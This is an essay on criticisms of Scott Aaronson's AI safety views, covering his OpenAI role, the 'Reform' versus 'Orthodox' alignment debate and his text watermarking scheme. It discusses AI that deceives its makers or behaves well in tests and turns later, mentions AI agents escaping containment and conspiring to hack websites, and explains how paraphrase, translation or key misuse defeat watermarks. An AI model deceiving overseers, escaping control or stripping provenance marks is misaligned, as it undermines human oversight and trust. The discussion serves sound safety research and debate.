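# Criticisms of Scott Aaronson's AI safety stance, and his replies

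## Aaronson's position in 2022 and the objection to his working at OpenAI

Scott Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who has spent most of his career on quantum computing. Since 2005 he has written a blog, Shtetl-Optimized, which many people who worry about AI read. From 2022 to 2024 he worked on AI safety for OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, while publicly arguing for a moderate view of the dangers. People who think advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction called him complacent and accused him of using his reputation to help a company that was racing to build it. People more concerned with the harms AI does now thought he was adding to the industry's hype. Others doubted the main thing he built at OpenAI, a watermark (a hidden statistical signal) for AI-written text.

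In June 2022, Aaronson announced in *OpenAI!* that he was taking a year's leave from his university to work at OpenAI. The move began when readers of his blog asked what it would take to get him to work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems, especially those more capable than people, pursue what people intend. He answered that he would need a technical question, even a small one, that he had some hope of answering. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, saw the exchange and wrote to ask whether he meant it.

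His job was to think about theoretical foundations, and in particular whether computational complexity, the study of how much computation a problem takes, had anything to offer. He arrived with some candidate projects: a theory of learning in settings where one wrong move kills the learner, an account of what it means to "explain" a neural network's output and how hard such explanations are to compute, and a study of how a weaker agent might check a stronger one's work. He worked mostly from home in Texas, kept 30% of his time for his quantum research centre, and signed a non-disclosure agreement. Aaronson (2022) told a lecture audience that November that he could not discuss certain topics, such as the abilities of the newest systems. His leave was planned for one year but lasted two. In an interview with The Texas Orator (2024), he said he had been on leave "for a couple of years now",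 and he left OpenAI that summer.

Aaronson deliberately came late to AI alignment. The field's best-known voice was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had argued since the 2000s that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone. Aaronson knew the argument for about 15 years but kept his distance because he didn't see what anyone could usefully do about it yet, even if it was right. By 2022, Yudkowsky had concluded that humanity was almost certainly doomed, while Aaronson, impressed by the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2, thought the field was finally getting interesting.

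He also found the field divided. People in AI ethics prioritized present harms, such as racial and gender bias in machine learning, while people in AI alignment worried about superhuman AI, and each group accused the other of missing the point. Aaronson thought both groups' concerns lay on one continuum, and that learning to align current systems would improve the odds of aligning future ones.

### Reform AI alignment

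In *Reform AI Alignment* (November 2022), Aaronson called his position the Reform branch of AI alignment, in contrast to the Orthodox branch of Yudkowsky and MIRI. He was replying, partly as a joke, to the many people who dismissed alignment as a modern end-times religion. If it was one, he said, it was now large enough to have both branches. He counted a large share of safety researchers in universities and companies as Reform too, and listed eight differences between the branches.

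| Issue | Orthodox | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| What decides the outcome | The choices of a few elite engineers over the next decade or two | AI is one of several entangled risks; a war over Taiwan, for example, could change who gets the best chips |
| The public | Most people cannot follow the issue, so experts must save them regardless | Winning broad public support for AI policy is close to a moral duty |
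| The main threat | An AI with strange goals of its own that deceives people while it plans to destroy them | That, but at least as much bad people using AI as a weapon, which becomes dangerous much sooner |
| Research on existing systems | Of limited interest, since their dangers are trivial by comparison | One of the only ways to find out which safety ideas are promising |
| Speed | "Foom": an AI goes from harmless-looking to lethal within hours or days | A slow disaster, visible decades ahead, that nobody has the incentives to stop |
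| The remedy | A "pivotal act" that prevents anyone from building a misaligned AI, such as worldwide surveillance run with an aligned one | Such an act could itself bring on the catastrophe |
| Mainstream science | Too slow, so its norms have to go | Has to join the effort |
| What intelligence alone can do | Nearly anything, such as tricking a laboratory into building nanobots | Less than that; even a hostile AI needs electricity, access to the physical world and probably human allies |

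Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who sided with the Orthodox and later quit OpenAI, responded to the list in a comment under the post. He accepted the first four rows as lopsided but basically right, and called the other four unfair. He wrote that even Yudkowsky had often spoken of a takeoff lasting something like six months, and that he himself expected a few months to a few years. The Orthodox also feared that a pivotal act would go wrong, he said, but they thought that without one somebody would build an unaligned AI anyway. They agreed that an AI needs electricity, but disputed how hard it would be for a clever and persuasive machine to recruit people who could supply it.

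Much of the remaining disagreement was about numbers. Kokotajlo guessed that there might be about a year in which people could destroy the world with AI before AIs could do so by themselves, and he put the chance that people would do so in that year at around 5%. He thought the risk from unaligned AI was far higher. Aaronson's list includes no such estimates, so readers can agree with it more easily than they can test it.

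The list rested on a rule about science, which he explained to Daniel Filan in an April 2023 interview for AXRP, a podcast on AI risk research. To make progress, a field needs either a clear mathematical theory or experiments, because researchers need some way to find out they are wrong besides their own judgment. Quantum computing had a precise theory for decades but hardly any experiments that would interest a theorist. Deep learning, the method behind modern AI, has almost no theory but enormous amounts of data. He thought alignment had spent decades with neither, so its researchers reasoned from first principles about an arbitrarily powerful mind. He compared this to theology, though he said he meant no derision. Now that GPT existed, they could try things and see what failed.

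### Objections to the method and the labels

Kokotajlo pointed out that the Orthodox agreed feedback from reality was scarce, and that this was a large part of why they were so pessimistic. He wanted to know concretely how studying an image generator's failures would show which methods could align an AI capable of deceiving its makers.

A contributor to LessWrong, the forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, pushed the point further. Nobody gets to experiment on superhuman agents more than once, because a failed experiment may leave no one to run the next. So the theory has to come first: mathematics that describes the space of possible agents and picks out the ones aligned with human beings. The writer wanted a hundred research programmes of this sort and could find only one. The critic here accepts Aaronson's rule and argues that he chose the wrong half of it. (The writer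 retracted the post after an email from Aaronson, but the argument is a common one and did not depend on its author.)

Filan put a version of this objection to Aaronson, who conceded a good deal. If AI were to jump from GPT to a system that plots in secret and then strikes once, he would "tend to agree with Eliezer", because the problem sounded impossible. But he expected the ability to deceive to grow gradually, like any other ability. GPT had improved at mathematics in stages, making the kinds of mistakes he knew from grading exams. Its attempts at deception were still comically bad. Asked for a sorting program that secretly treated the number five differently, it had written code with a condition named "not five" that checked whether the number was five. He thought this put it at a preschooler's level, and that researchers would be able to practise on AI that deceived like an elementary-school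 child before they faced AI that deceived like an adult.

Sudden jumps worried him more, since language models had already shown some. If such a jump led straight to an existentially dangerous system, he would mourn for civilisation, but he did not see what anyone could have done. Preventing it would have meant halting technology without a reason the rest of the world could recognise. He would join the doomers' camp if some measured score rose with model size and the trend, extended a little further, reached a level people had already agreed to call dangerous.

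Aaronson called the gradual scenario both more plausible and more productive to work on. Its being more productive is a sound reason for a scientist to choose it, but doesn't make it more likely, and a critic who expects a sharp jump will hear an admission that Reform alignment has no plan for one. The gradual picture has held up fairly well so far. By September 2026, in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) counted AI agents that broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites among the warning signs that had arrived, and he had come to think Yudkowsky was right about the century's greatest challenge. The signs came before the catastrophe, as he had predicted, but his bet also depended on people making good use of them.

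Aaronson had not given up on theory either. In *Reform AI Alignment*, the slides for a May 2023 talk, Aaronson (2023) described a problem he thought much simpler than AI deception but still beyond the classical theory of machine learning. The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed it in 1946. Call something "grue" if it is green until some future date, say 1 January 2030, and blue from then on. Every emerald examined so far fits "green" and "grue" equally well, so why do we conclude that emeralds are green? Similarly, if an AI behaves well in every test, its record fits both an honest system and one that will turn on its makers later. Aaronson suspected that the answer lay in sparsity, roughly a learner's built-in preference for rules with few components. His sketch falls short of the theory the LessWrong critic was asking for, but it addresses the right problem. He ended the slides by arguing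 that even if the doomers were right, one might as well pursue such openings, "or what's the better agenda?"

The labels "Orthodox" and "Reform" annoyed people more than the method did. One LessWrong reader complained that Aaronson had endorsed the idea of AI safety as a religion, split the field into two tribes, chosen names that made one sound hidebound and the other like a repair of something broken, and then placed himself in the second. Another objected that alignment is a matter of facts and predictions, to which religious categories are irrelevant. Readers also complained that the categories did not fit. A commenter on his blog wrote that the listed views split real clusters of opinion instead of separating one cluster from another. A reader called Ilio scored his own beliefs and came out Reform on five points, Orthodox on two and neither on one.

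That last complaint seems to me the most justified if a reader wants to use the list as a guide to the field. The charge of tribalism is harder to defend, because anyone can dispute the list row by row, as Kokotajlo did. Still, "Orthodox" is a loaded word for people whose view was fringe for twenty years. Aaronson kept it, and used the labels again at the May 2023 talk.

### The objection to the job

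Some LessWrong readers had doubts about the job before Aaronson started it. One asked how confident anyone could be that the work was a good idea on balance, given that he would be doing it at OpenAI, of all places. The same reader wanted to know what Paul Christiano thought. Christiano had been Aaronson's student at MIT, had helped start OpenAI's safety group, and had since left to found the Alignment Research Center. Another reader found an answer Christiano had given a year earlier about whether alignment researchers should apply to OpenAI. Christiano had been broadly positive about people going there to apply the best available methods to the most advanced models. The reader admitted that Aaronson would not quite be doing that, but said theoretical work seemed even less likely to speed up the building of more powerful AI. The worst realistic outcome anyone in the thread named was that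 Aaronson would give OpenAI unwarranted confidence in how well aligned its systems were. Someone else thought he should take the year off and do the same work independently.

Some people on social media put the objection more bluntly, saying that OpenAI had hired Aaronson so that it could point to him as evidence that it took safety seriously. Within days, he added a reply to his announcement. He wrote that he could not prove that people should not worry about this, and that "whatever work I do on the topic will have to speak for itself." He also said that, for what it was worth, the people he had met had engaged with the questions in detail, much as they would if they believed what they said.

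The complaint had grown by March 2023, after ChatGPT had come out, Microsoft had teamed up with OpenAI, and Google had begun hurrying to respond. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson described a trip to the San Francisco area on which his rationalist friends (members of the community around Yudkowsky and LessWrong) repeatedly asked him how he could defend the company's existence. They argued that it had started exactly the race they had all hoped to avoid and used up the little time left for solving alignment. He answered that his role was to make OpenAI's products safer, and asked whether they would rather he didn't, or whether he should be working on something else. They told him to carry on, but wondered why he did not seem "more sad and defeated" about it.

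The story is good and probably fair, but it settles less than it appears to, because his friends were asking about OpenAI and he replied about himself. Someone can think that the company should not exist and also that, since it does, it should employ people like Aaronson.

Aaronson gave Filan a more direct answer about the race itself. He said OpenAI was being criticized from both sides, by Yudkowsky, who thought its founding had doomed the world by forcing competitors to speed up, and by people furious that a company with "open" in its name disclosed so little. Aaronson thought that tools like GPT were coming regardless, and he preferred that the public see them early and have time to react. If OpenAI held back, he argued, Facebook, Google or the Chinese government would not. DALL-E 2 had elaborate restrictions on what it would draw, but within two or three months a rival model, Stable Diffusion,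 was available without them. That example shows how little one company's restraint can achieve once others are close behind. It is a weaker answer to the rationalists, who were complaining about timing, because OpenAI could still have started the race too soon even if it would have begun anyway.

I don't think useful safety work can by itself answer the charge that Aaronson lent OpenAI legitimacy. Good work by a respected scientist makes a company's products safer, but it also makes the company look safer to recruits, regulators and other academics. The company deserves that better reputation only if it acts on what its safety researchers find. Aaronson saw this difficulty himself, and told Filan that any safety measure is only as good as the AI maker's willingness to deploy it. His watermark existed as a working prototype in early 2023, but in May 2024, with a few months left on his contract,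 he was still trying to get it deployed. Beyond his research, he wrote in the March 2023 post that he "fully" endorsed a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on how the company planned to handle the arrival of human-level AI, and that he hoped society would hold the company to it. Nobody has measured how much any of this helped OpenAI's reputation.

### What he said about OpenAI's conduct

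In November 2023 OpenAI's board abruptly dismissed Altman. Nearly all the staff signed a letter demanding his return, and he was back within days. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, sided with the board at first but then changed his mind. Aaronson talked to Sutskever almost every week, but he wrote in *Updates!* that he knew no more than what was in the newspapers. When the logician Robert Solovay asked whether he had signed the letter, Aaronson said he had not, because he was a contractor with an academic career to return to and it did not seem his place. He thought the board had "astronomically screwed up" its messaging and execution, but he would not judge the decision itself without knowing what had prompted it.

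Aaronson later concluded from the affair that a bad feeling among safety researchers would never be enough to bring about a slowdown. He thought it would take dramatic evidence, from real life or a controlled experiment, so he came to value research on dangerous capabilities more highly.

Aaronson's position faced a harder test in May 2024, when Sutskever and Leike resigned. They had recruited Aaronson and been his bosses on the Superalignment team, which OpenAI then broke up and merged into other groups. In a blunt public statement, reproduced in *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, Leike said he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. He wanted far more effort to go into preparing for the next generations of models. Kokotajlo had also quit. He told a reporter that he had joined hoping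 OpenAI would behave more responsibly as it approached human-level AI, but had gradually lost trust that it would. A forum thread about recent OpenAI departures quotes the article.

In *Openness on OpenAI*, Aaronson was sad about the resignations and gentle with the company. He wrote that in two years he had never found people privately mocking those who took safety seriously. He found the people he met earnest about the mission, though he admitted that they were mostly safety people. He said it was fair to ask whether good intentions could survive bad incentives, and that he did not know.

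Commenters suggested that OpenAI's leaders might be hiding a scheme from Aaronson. Seth Finkelstein replied that nobody with any sense explains the scheme to the useful idiots, and John Schilling asked why such people would speak candidly to someone like Aaronson. Aaronson answered that he could not rule out a secret scheme, but that the simplest explanation was that nearly everyone at OpenAI believed in the mission and understood it in different ways. He knew most of the people who had left OpenAI, and their view of the leadership's motives was closer to his than to Schilling's.

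A commenter called hnau made a better point that doesn't assume a conspiracy. Technology companies often keep a team going to placate valued technical staff, and engineers call such a team a "science project". hnau suggested that Aaronson might have been on one at OpenAI without realizing it. Aaronson's reports of his colleagues' sincerity aren't evidence either way, because sincere people work on science projects too. Leike's statement is relevant because he had run the team, could see what resources it got, and left over the company's priorities.

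Aaronson's most careful reply was that the right standard for OpenAI depends on whether one takes AI catastrophe seriously. He argued that people who do may reasonably hold the company to "ridiculously, world-historically high standards" and criticise it for falling short, while everyone else should judge it like other companies, in which case it compared very well with the makers of leaded gasoline and cigarettes. This is fair, but Aaronson had gone to OpenAI because he thought worrying about superhuman AI had become prudent, so he too had reason to hold the company to the higher standard.

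After Aaronson left OpenAI, he talked about his time there on Win-Win, Liv Boeree and Igor Kurganov's podcast. Liron Shapira replayed the interview with running commentary in *Scott Aaronson Makes Me Think OpenAI's "Safety" Is Fake, Clueless, Reckless* (2024), an episode of Doom Debates, the show he runs to warn the public of imminent extinction from AI. Shapira calls Aaronson one of his biggest intellectual influences and says he learned much of his complexity theory from him. The criticism was sharper because he treated Aaronson's account as honest evidence against the AI companies. He wrote that the interview confirmed his worst fears that the companies were "laughably clueless" about how to achieve any safety and were pushing ahead recklessly when the adult thing would be to slow down.

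This is thin evidence about OpenAI. Aaronson was a part-time theorist working from Texas on problems he had largely chosen himself, so what he knew is a poor guide to the whole company's safety work. But he and Shapira had similar views of the state of the science. Aaronson had opened his first post about the job by admitting that he did not know what his field could contribute, and his slides the next year described alignment as only just emerging from a time with neither data nor theory. Shapira concluded from this ignorance that the companies should stop, while Aaronson had concluded that it was an exciting time to start work. Neither conclusion follows without a further view of how much time there is and whether anyone could make the companies stop.

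Aaronson did not campaign against OpenAI after leaving. OpenAI had heard that its rivals were making progress on a famous problem about fluid flow, and had put vastly greater resources into it than they had. In September 2026 Aaronson allowed that some might call this "unsportsmanlike", but declined to judge the dispute. Others continued the argument over jobs like his. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

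## The dispute over watermarking AI text, 2022 to 2026

Aaronson began work on the watermark in the summer of 2022, after trolls on his blog impersonated people so convincingly that he started to think about how much easier GPT would make impersonation. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* that November, he explained that most of the bad uses he could think of depended on hiding the machine's part in the writing, including cheating on essays, flooding blogs with propaganda, and copying someone's style to incriminate them. A way to recognise GPT's text would make all of these harder. ChatGPT came out within weeks, and teachers began asking for a way to detect its text.

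Aaronson had considered two simpler ideas. The first was for OpenAI to store everything its models wrote and look up suspect passages. But people edit what they copy, so the company would have to search for fragments, and its answers might reveal what other customers had been doing. The second was to train another AI to tell human from machine writing. Several such classifiers existed by early 2023 and did better than chance, but they also flagged parts of the Bible and the Declaration of Independence as AI-written. Aaronson expected them to get worse as language models got better, because a language model's purpose is to predict what a human would write.

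Critics of the watermark often conflated three questions: whether it works on unaltered text, whether it survives a user determined to remove it, and whether companies would adopt it.

### How the scheme works

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software around the model draws one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson's watermarking method replaces the random draw without changing the probabilities.

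His replacement uses a pseudorandom function, a calculation that combines its input with a secret key and returns a number that looks random to anyone without the key. For each candidate token *i*, the function takes the last few tokens together with the candidate and returns a number r_i between 0 and 1. The lecture covered only the simplest case, in which the model finds several tokens equally likely and the software picks the one with the highest number. Aaronson gave Filan the general rule a few months later. The software picks the token with the largest value of

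r_i^(1/p_i)

where p_i is the token's probability.

Suppose the model gives "grey" a probability of 0.8 and "overcast" 0.2, and the function returns 0.7 for "grey" and 0.9 for "overcast". Then "grey" scores 0.7^1.25, or about 0.64, and "overcast" scores 0.9^5, or about 0.59. "Grey" wins despite its lower number. "Overcast" would have needed a number above about 0.915 to win.

Over many draws, this rule picks each token *i* as often as its probability under the model, p_i, requires. Picking the largest r_i^(1/p_i) is the same as picking the smallest −ln(r_i)/p_i. If r_i is uniformly random, −ln(r_i) behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens on average once per unit of time. Dividing by p_i gives the waiting time for an event that happens at rate p_i. Among several such independent events, each happens first with a probability proportional to its rate. The rates here add up to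 1, so token *i* has the shortest waiting time, and is picked, with probability p_i.

One remaining difference from ordinary sampling is that the same prompt would always produce the same text, because the same preceding tokens always give the same numbers. Aaronson suggested mixing in some true randomness, though this would weaken the mark. The theorists Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir later improved the scheme so that nobody without the key can feasibly tell marked output from unmarked.

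The detector needs the text and the key, but not the prompt or the model's probabilities. It recomputes r for each token in the text and adds up ln(1/(1−r)). In ordinary text, r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so each token adds 1 on average. Watermarked text scores higher because the software favoured tokens with high values of r.

Suppose a model writes a passage of 100 tokens, each time choosing between two equally likely options. The software always picks the option with the higher r, which raises the average contribution per token from 1 to 1.5. The passage should score about 150, while unmarked text of the same length should score about 100, with a standard deviation of 10. Fewer than one unmarked passage in 100,000 would reach 150 by luck. If someone rewrites the passage and destroys the signal in 80 of the 100 tokens, the expected score falls to 20 × 1.5 + 80 × 1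 = 110, and about one unmarked passage in six scores that high.

A token with probability 1 is chosen whatever its number is, so it carries no signal. GPT gave "hill" a probability above 99% after "The ball rolls down the", and a list of prime numbers leaves the model almost no choice. Aaronson proved that the number of tokens the detector needs grows like ln(1/α)/δ², where α is the acceptable chance of error and δ is the average entropy per token, a measure of how open the model's choices are. Halving the entropy quadruples the length required, while reducing the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles it. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a prototype, and in practice a few hundred tokens gave a reasonable signal.

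### Does it work on unaltered text?

Many people first objected that a watermark must make the writing worse. Aaronson spent much of 2022 and 2023 explaining why it need not, and had to do so again in August 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would watermark Claude's text. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, argued that a writing tool should not give up "an iota" of clarity to hide clues about where its text came from. In the comments on *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson called Gruber an ignoramus on this topic. He wrote that the watermark had no original document to spoil, because only "a cloud of probabilities" existed before the model randomly drew its words.

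In *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text*, Gruber (2026) told other critics, on Hacker News and elsewhere, that he knew models choose their words partly at random. He hoped that a watermark could avoid reducing quality, but thought it highly unlikely. A reader of Aaronson's blog found a likely source of the disagreement. Gruber had linked to an explainer that demonstrated a kind of watermark that raises the probabilities of a secret set of words, which can lower quality. His worry was reasonable for those schemes, but Aaronson's and Anthropic's leave the probabilities unchanged.

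Google DeepMind ran the largest test and published its SynthID-Text watermark in *Nature* in October 2024. SynthID-Text chooses each token by a tournament. It draws a group of candidates from the model's probabilities, so a likely token can enter several times. It then pairs the candidates and scores each one with a keyed function. The higher scorer in each pair advances, with ties broken at random. Later rounds use other keyed functions until one token is left. The key is equally likely to favour any candidate, so on average each token keeps its original chance of being chosen. A detector with the key checks whether a text's tokens have unusually high scores.

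Google watermarked a share of its Gemini model's live responses and compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for marked and unmarked text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Google found no statistically significant difference, and people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw none either. Mowshowitz, a blogger who defended Anthropic's decision, puts the live test's size at 20 million. Such ratings are a crude measure of prose quality, but a test that large would probably have detected any general decline.

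Short passages are harder to watermark. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the European Union's code of practice on marking AI content, said that quality suffers only in very short texts, as summarised in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. She said the drafters had discussed a threshold with the major providers and set it at 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Computer code is less settled. Aaronson told a commenter that most code has plenty of entropy, because programmers can name variables freely and write *a+b* or *b+a*. The commenter was unconvinced, because models copy the conventions of existing code and formatting tools remove most of the remaining variety. Anthropic's position is closer to the commenter's, as it says that code generally carries less of the mark than other text and that the mark will sit mostly in places such as programmers' comments.

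### Does it survive a determined user?

Aaronson conceded from the start that enough effort would defeat his scheme. It tolerates light editing because the score is a sum over short runs of tokens, most of which survive. The prototype used runs of five, so changing one token spoils at most five terms. Shorter runs would withstand more editing but make the watermark easier to notice. A full paraphrase or a translation leaves almost no original runs, and he told Filan that he did not know how to defend against either. He said he could probably spend five or ten years on watermarking and still not fully solve it.

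*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, a 2023 paper by Sadasivan and colleagues, showed experimentally that paraphrasing weakened several kinds of detector, including watermarks. It also proved that the best possible detector gets worse as the statistical difference between machine and human text shrinks. The proof assumes that better models will close that gap. The result is a serious problem for classifiers but matters less for an unaltered watermark, which deliberately adds a difference that only the holder of the key can detect. Paraphrasing removes much of that difference.

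*Watermarks in the Sand*, by Zhang and colleagues, argues that for any watermark, some attacker with limited computing power and no key can remove it. The paper assumes that the attacker can judge whether an altered text is still as good as the original, and can make small changes that eventually lead to a wide range of equally good texts. Aaronson, an old friend of co-author Boaz Barak, accepts the result as showing that no method will be completely foolproof under plausible assumptions. Two of his commenters doubted the assumptions, because some good versions of a text may be reachable only by rewriting it from scratch, and because the attack could require an astronomically large number of small changes, which would make it inefficient.

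Neither paper bears much on Aaronson's main reply, which is about how much effort people will put into avoiding detection. In Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025), he said most academic cheaters are "pretty low effort, otherwise they'd do the work", and called the watermark one more tool in the arsenal. Mowshowitz offers some evidence for the point about effort. Anyone can revise a text until it passes Pangram, a commercial classifier, but he observes that almost nobody does and that people get caught. The observation is suggestive, but it would miss cheaters who did revise their text until it passed.

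The reply is convincing about student cheating but much weaker for the other misuses that Aaronson listed in 2022. A propaganda operation has staff, money and a strong reason to clean its text, and so does someone trying to frame an enemy. If the watermark catches only lazy users, it is useful to schools but can't fulfill the hope of hindering most misuse of GPT at once.

Aaronson's longer-term answer is to watermark the ideas in a text, so that the signal survives rewording. He had doubts about this too, and asked Filan whether anyone would want GPT restricted to one way of writing. In December 2025, in *Theory and AI Alignment*, he called it the interesting research question but said he did not know how to define such a watermark precisely. The following August he wrote that recent work on it seemed to succeed, though without theoretical guarantees. A commenter noted that the method he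 had linked to uses the meaning of the context but still marks individual tokens, so local rewording can weaken the signal.

Users can also avoid the mark by choosing a model that doesn't have one. Aaronson's scheme runs in the software that draws the tokens, outside the neural network, so it affects only people who use the company's own service. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, whose trained network is free for anyone to copy, also controls how the tokens are drawn. Aaronson told Filan it was an open problem whether a developer could build a mark into the weights that nobody could remove without retraining the model. One of his commenters concluded in 2026 that European law required the impossible, because it would have to govern every small model on every private computer.

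### Who may check, and who gets accused

Even if the watermark works and the user leaves it alone, somebody still has to check for it. Filan asked whether OpenAI could publish the key. Aaronson answered that anyone could then run a detector, but an attacker could also keep altering a text until the detector no longer found the watermark, or put OpenAI's watermark on vile text that its model had never written. The key has to stay secret to prevent such forgeries, although he thought a permanent link to the genuine conversation would be a simpler way to prove what GPT had said.

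With a secret key, everyone has to trust the company. Filan imagined police asking OpenAI whether its model had written a letter that helped terrorists, when an honest answer would embarrass the company. Aaronson said the ideal would be a public key that only detects the mark and a private key that inserts it, but he did not know how to build that. His practical suggestion, which he repeated to Axios in 2025, was a web page where people paste in text and OpenAI reports whether the mark is there. OpenAI had been wary of this from the beginning because attackers could use the page too.

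False accusations are the most serious worry for the people a detector would judge, and here watermarks have an advantage over classifiers. The watermark detector's numbers come from a secret key that has nothing to do with how anyone writes, so whoever runs it can calculate the rate of false alarms and choose it in advance. If a university checks 50,000 honest essays at an error rate of one in a thousand, it will wrongly flag about 50. At one in a million it will probably flag none, and by Aaronson's formula it needs only twice as much text from each student.

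The calculation does not help people who wrote their own text and then used AI on it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out that a press office which uses Claude to clean up or translate a human draft could give it an AI watermark. Anthropic says that light proofreading leaves too few of Claude's words to register, but that a translation carries the full mark because Claude chose every word. Its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Aaronson had said in 2022 that a detector could in principle work out which parts of a long text came from GPT. That would help with a pasted paragraph, but not with a student who wrote an essay in Spanish and had Claude translate it into English. A teacher who treats the mark as proof of cheating would wrongly conclude that this student cheated, even if the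 detector worked correctly.

### Will companies adopt it?

In 2022 Aaronson hoped that OpenAI would include the watermark in future releases of GPT. In August 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had a working tool but was holding it back. According to the story's opening, reproduced in OODA Loop's *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*, OpenAI had debated the project for roughly two years, and the tool had been ready to release for about one. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," an insider said. BGR, summarising the same report, put the tool's accuracy at 99.9%. That figure fits Aaronson's theory for long, unaltered passages, but by itself it doesn't show how many of the errors were missed texts and how many were false alarms.

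A survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023 found that people worldwide supported a detection tool by four to one, according to a *Journal* passage quoted in Willison (2024). But BGR reported that a survey of ChatGPT users suggested such a tool would put off about a third of them. These results are compatible, since people may well want to know whether others used AI while preferring to keep quiet about their own use.

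OpenAI gave different reasons in public. It said that the watermark did poorly against translation and wholesale rewording, and that it might stigmatise AI as a writing aid for non-native English speakers, according to Tom's Guide's *Watch out, students!*. Both concerns were genuine, and Aaronson had been open about the first for nearly two years. But he has since written that the leadership worried mostly that customers would dislike watermarking and leave for a rival that didn't do it. The survey of users makes his account believable.

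He saw this as a collective-action problem. If only one company watermarked its text, that company would bear all the disadvantages, so the obvious remedy was a law that binds all of them. He had hoped California would pass one, but the state's law, which took effect on 2 August 2026, covers audiovisual content and exempts text.

Google had deployed SynthID in Gemini without a law requiring it. Aaronson called its method "extremely similar" to his own but complained that people had to apply to use the detector and that Google was stingy with access. Mowshowitz, however, says the detector is public. Aaronson's account fits better with the fact that professors were still begging him for a way to check their students' essays.

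Unlike California, the European Union then required providers to mark synthetic text, as well as images, audio and video, in a form that machines can detect. This duty, in Article 50 of the AI Act, has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*).

Anthropic signed the EU's code of practice in July, along with about 190 others. It chose a version of SynthID-Text and traced the approach to Aaronson's 2022 proposal. It is applying the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way yet to limit the mark by region, and is adding it to older models over a period of months. Users cannot turn the mark off, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*. Edwards (2026) noted in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* that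 by the end of August a developer had already released a tool for removing it.

OpenAI followed on 5 October with a narrower rollout. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, reports that OpenAI's system, textGrain, marks the text of eligible users in the EU, and that developers who build on OpenAI's models can opt in anywhere. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* still describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations", and the company's own tests showed that editing can weaken the mark. The old commercial worry is now much weaker inside the EU, because the law there binds OpenAI's rivals too. Outside the EU, OpenAI has left ChatGPT's text unmarked by default.

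Aaronson wrote "Thanks, EU!" in August, surprised that watermarking was happening at all. His colleagues have gained little from it so far. OpenAI is opening its detector to researchers first. Anthropic has promised a detection service, but on 20 November Stellman (2026) found in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still had no way to test for Claude's mark. When professors ask Aaronson how to catch students using AI, he mainly sends them to Pangram, which detects AI text without using watermarks.

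## The charges of hype and neglect of present harms, 2022 to 2026

Although Aaronson's watermark addressed harms that were already happening, such as cheating and impersonation, people who put present harms first still criticised him. They argued that language models are much less capable than he implies, so his excitement helps to sell an overrated product. They also argued that talk of future catastrophe draws attention from what AI is doing to people now, and flatters the companies by making their products sound powerful. A critic can hold either view without the other, since someone who thinks the models are brilliant may still object to who owns them.

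The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. They described a language model as a system that strings together bits of its training text according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. They also worried about biased training data and the cost of ever larger models, so the paper contains early forms of both objections.

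In March 2023, an open letter asked AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. The same four researchers responded with a statement complaining that the letter focused on imaginary future minds and passed over exploited workers, data taken without permission and the concentration of power in a few companies. They were criticising the letter and the thinking behind it, not Aaronson. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus did criticise Aaronson by name, and readers of Aaronson's blog accused him directly of neglecting present harms.

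### Both camps' worries, and whether GPT should exist

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls Aaronson admitting in a November 2022 lecture that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing. Aaronson had since learned that the two communities "despise each other", and compared them to the rival Judean liberation fronts in Monty Python. His May 2023 slides set the ethics camp's fear, "AI-Dystopia", beside the alignment camp's, "Paperclipalypse", and gave both camps the same advice: "Whatever the worry, start where you can make progress!"

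This is good advice for a scientist choosing a project, but it favours problems that scientists can solve. The slides listed watermarks, hidden backdoors for controlling a model, tests for dangerous abilities and several questions in learning theory, but not the pay of people who label training data or who owns the models. The last two need laws and bargaining more than theorems, so a critic could accept that Aaronson took present harms seriously and still find most of them missing from his agenda.

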